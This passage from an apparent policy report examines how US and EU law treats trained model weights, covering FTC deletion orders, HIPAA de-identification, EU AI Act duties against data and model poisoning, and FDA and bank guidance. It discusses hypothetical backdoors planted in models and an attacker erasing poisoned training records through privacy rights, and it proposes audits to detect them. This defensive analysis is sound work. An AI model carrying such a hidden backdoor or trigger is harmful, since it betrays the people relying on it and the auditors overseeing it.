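In the US, by contrast, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order a company to delete a model without first showing that the weights reveal anyone, because it polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In 2021 it said Everalbum had misled users about face recognition in its photo app and had kept photos after people closed their accounts. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using a face-recognition system that wrongly marked customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the customers'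 images and any models developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same.

Both cases ended in settlements, so they don't establish a general rule about model weights. The FTC's approach is simpler to apply than the EDPB's because nobody has to measure what a model leaks. But it protects people only when a company has done something wrong, even though a model from a company that did nothing wrong can expose them just as badly.

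### HIPAA and the weights

The main US health-privacy law, HIPAA, covers most hospitals, doctors and insurers, and contractors that handle patient data for them. They can treat records as de-identified if a qualified expert determines and documents that the risk of identification is very small. They can also do so if they remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, full-face photographs and most dates, and don't actually know that the remaining information could identify someone.

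These rules deal with health information and don't mention model weights. A hospital that trains a model on properly de-identified records will probably treat the weights as de-identified too. But de-identification doesn't stop membership inference. If the hospital trained the model on full notes, as in the Yale experiment, it can't argue that the weights are de-identified because the records were. Weights that can reproduce names may well count as protected information.

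Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that evidence of a leak could cast doubt on whether a hospital still has no "actual knowledge" that its data could identify someone. They add that it is unclear exactly how this condition applies to models. The condition could discourage hospitals from testing their models, because a test may reveal something that removes their legal protection, and without one they can still say they didn't know. The European approach instead encourages testing, because a developer with no test results has trouble showing that its model is anonymous.

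The expert route is more promising because an expert could examine the model and the planned release together, much as a European regulator would. However, HIPAA generally does not cover a stranger who downloads the model from a public site, so a hospital that wants to limit later use has to rely on a contract.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

An anonymous model can still contain a backdoor. The EU deals with tampering mainly in Article 15 of its AI Act, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must make these systems resilient against outsiders who try to change how the systems behave. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to what the Act calls data poisoning (manipulation of the training data) and model poisoning (manipulation of pre-trained components used in training). The article also covers misleading inputs and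 attacks on confidentiality.

This fits several of the attacks in earlier sections. Poisoned loan records are data poisoning, and a base model altered before a hospital tunes it is model poisoning. Eve's change to Bob's finished model isn't quite model poisoning, but she is an outsider changing what a system does. The article doesn't specify which scanner providers must use or how many backdoors it has to catch. That may be sensible, since no scanner is yet reliable enough to be compulsory.

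The three kinds of model in question don't all count as high-risk:

- **Credit.** The Act covers systems that assess whether people are creditworthy but exempts those that detect financial fraud. The bank's loan model is therefore high-risk and its card-fraud model isn't.
- **Faces.** The Act covers systems that identify people remotely, without their active involvement. It exempts those that only confirm that somebody is who they claim to be. Alice's door lock probably falls outside, because employees present themselves to it, while the same model on a street camera would be covered. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties start in December 2027, may cover the lock instead.
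- **Medicine.** Tonekaboni and colleagues explain that clinical AI is high-risk when it is, or helps to ensure the safety of, a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The Act separately lists systems for triage of emergency patients, which might include the French hospital's model.

None of these duties applies yet. They were originally due to apply to credit and face systems in August 2026. According to CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules*, governments proposed moving the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. Both dates became law in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems put on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until somebody significantly changes their design,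 so a bank that installs a loan model in November 2027 may be able to run it for years without meeting Article 15.

The Act also requires a provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a component, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs. This would give a European bank a reason to demand Snoogle's training records. But the duty doesn't apply to most components published under a free and open-source licence, so somebody who takes Bob's model from a public site may get no help from him.

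The GDPR requires anyone who holds personal data to protect it, and this duty covers a model's weights if they fail the EDPB's test for anonymity. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has also required EU banks to manage the risks of using outside technology suppliers.

### US guidance for medical devices and banks

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, which generally includes programs that analyse scans. Makers of devices that can connect to the internet must give the FDA a plan for handling newly discovered security weaknesses and a list of the software in the device. The FDA explains what it expects in its general guidance on device cybersecurity, which it reissued in February 2026 to match new quality rules.

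A list of software would show that a device uses a particular model, but not what the model has learned. The FDA addressed that problem more directly in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which lists data poisoning and the leaking of training data among the threats makers should consider. The draft did not prescribe a test for backdoors. FDA guidance is advisory, but a company that ignores it may have trouble getting a device approved.

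US bank supervisors have long asked banks to have models checked by people who did not build them. In April 2026 they replaced their best-known guidance on this, from 2011, with a version that excludes generative AI and AI agents. The new guidance still covers the bank's loan model, but not a customer-service chatbot that might repeat its tuning data.

Under the 2011 guidance, a bank whose vendor refuses to explain how its model works should rely more on testing the results. This is reasonable for ordinary errors but would not catch Snoogle. The guidance on outside suppliers that the same agencies issued in June 2023 is more useful. Under it, a bank remains responsible for work it has outsourced, and the suggested contract terms include a right to audit the supplier, which the bank could use to inspect the training code and data before it accepts the model. The bank would have to negotiate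 this right before signing, because the guidance gives it no power over a supplier who refuses.

### When privacy rules remove the evidence

An investigator who suspects a backdoor would want the original training records, but the GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The possibility of a future investigation is a weak reason to keep 40,000 medical records after a model is finished.

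Privacy law may not give developers any other reason to keep training data. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* advises that a developer who can't identify the people in its training data need not keep the data just to answer their requests. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documents, including a description of the training data, for ten years, but it doesn't require them to keep the data itself. Regulators can demand full access to the training data, but they can't examine it if the provider has lawfully deleted it.

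The conflict is greatest for face data. Illinois's biometric privacy law requires companies to destroy face data once they have finished with it, and no later than three years after their last contact with the person. An order like the one against Rite Aid removes both images and models, including the clean original that an investigator might compare with altered copies still in circulation. Loan and hospital records usually survive longer because other laws require it. US lenders must keep most consumer loan applications for 25 months, but a lender might not record which applications it used for training, or in what form.

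An attacker who planted a trigger in his own loan application could later use his privacy rights to ask the bank to erase the application, which would remove the evidence. A European bank can refuse if it needs the record for a legal claim, but it would first have to suspect him.

Organisations can preserve some evidence without keeping the records by storing the training software, its settings and random numbers, and a checksum of the whole dataset. If a copy of the data turns up later, perhaps at a hospital that contributed to it, the checksum will show whether it matches the original, but not which rows were poisoned. Separate checksums for each row would be more useful but less private, because an attacker could guess the contents of a short record and check whether the checksum matched.

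Alternatively, the organisation could keep the records encrypted for a fixed period, with someone outside the team that built the model holding the key. It would have to state the purpose and end date in advance and show that it needed the data for that long. A year might be easy to justify for a model that approves loans automatically, but indefinite storage would not be. A one-year delay in deletion would not help with a backdoor that nobody uses for three years.

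The best time to investigate is therefore before the records are deleted. A hospital could admit an auditor to the secure research environment where it trained the model, while the data, software and weights are still there. The auditor could search the records for poisoning, retrain the model and run both a backdoor scanner and a membership attack. She would leave with a short report and a signed checksum of the weights she had examined, and the hospital could then delete the records on schedule. Anyone who later downloaded the model could use the checksum to confirm that it was the one she had examined.

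The AI Act already moves in this direction by letting regulators examine training data through remote access with security safeguards. The auditor could still miss a backdoor as well hidden as Snoogle's. She would also need permission to use patients' records for a security check, and the hospital should write that permission into its agreements before it collects the records.
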